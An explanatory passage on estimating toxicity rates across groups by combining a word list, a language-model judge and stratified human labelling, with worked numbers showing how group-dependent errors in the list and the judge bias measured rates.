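Researchers can combine a word list, a language model and human readers. They first run a long list that includes mild and ambiguous words, because at this stage a false alarm does less harm than a miss. A language model then classifies each flagged text in context. Finally, people label random samples for each group, including texts that the list didn't flag.

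The first two steps can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose that 10,000 of a million texts are toxic. A list with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 6,000 toxic texts and 49,500 harmless ones. If the judge correctly classifies 90% of the flagged toxic texts and 90% of the flagged harmless ones, 5,400 toxic texts and 4,950 harmless ones remain flagged. Precision rises from 11% to 52%. If the judge classified all million texts with the same accuracy, it would wrongly flag 99,000 of them, and its precision would be only about 8%.

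When a language model judges only the texts that a word list flags, the combined method can't have a higher sensitivity than the list. If the list catches 80% of the abuse of one group and 50% of the abuse of another, even a perfect judge leaves that difference in place. The judge can also add other differences between the groups.

In the invented example below, 2% of the texts about each group are toxic. The word list flags 5% of the harmless texts about each group, but it flags 80% of the toxic texts about A and 50% of those about B. The judge recognizes 90% of the toxic texts it reads. It wrongly labels 10% of the harmless flagged texts about A and 30% of those about B as toxic, perhaps because many of the latter contain reclaimed slurs.

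| | Share of texts, A | Toxic according to people, A | Share of texts, B | Toxic according to people, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List flags, judge agrees | 1.9% | 75% | 2.4% | 38% |
| List flags, judge disagrees | 4.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| List does not flag | 93.5% | 0.43% | 94.1% | 1.06% |

The list alone flags 6.5% of the texts about A and 5.9% of those about B, so A appears more toxic. After the judge removes some of the flags, the rates are 1.9% and 2.4%, and B appears more toxic, but neither result is right.

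To correct this with human labels, the researcher extends the stratified estimate described earlier to three rows:

true rate = sum over the three rows of (share of texts × share that people judge toxic).

For A, this gives 1.44% + 0.16% + 0.40% = 2.0%. For B, it gives 0.90% + 0.10% + 1.00% = 2.0%.

The list missed half of the toxic texts about B, and the toxicity rate is hardest to measure among the texts it didn't flag. If people read 1,000 unflagged texts about B, they will find about 11 toxic ones, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points in B's overall rate. Like a classifier, the judge can help by sorting the unflagged texts for the readers.

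Annotators' mistakes and disagreements affect the estimate however many texts they label. A new corpus also needs new labels, even if the word list and the judge stay the same.

Human labels can correct each group's measured rate, which is enough for a researcher who only needs the two rates. They don't correct the judge's decisions about individual texts. In the example, the judge still wrongly marks 1.5% of all texts about B as toxic, compared with 0.5% for A. A developer who deletes every marked text will therefore wrongly delete texts about B three times as often as texts about A.
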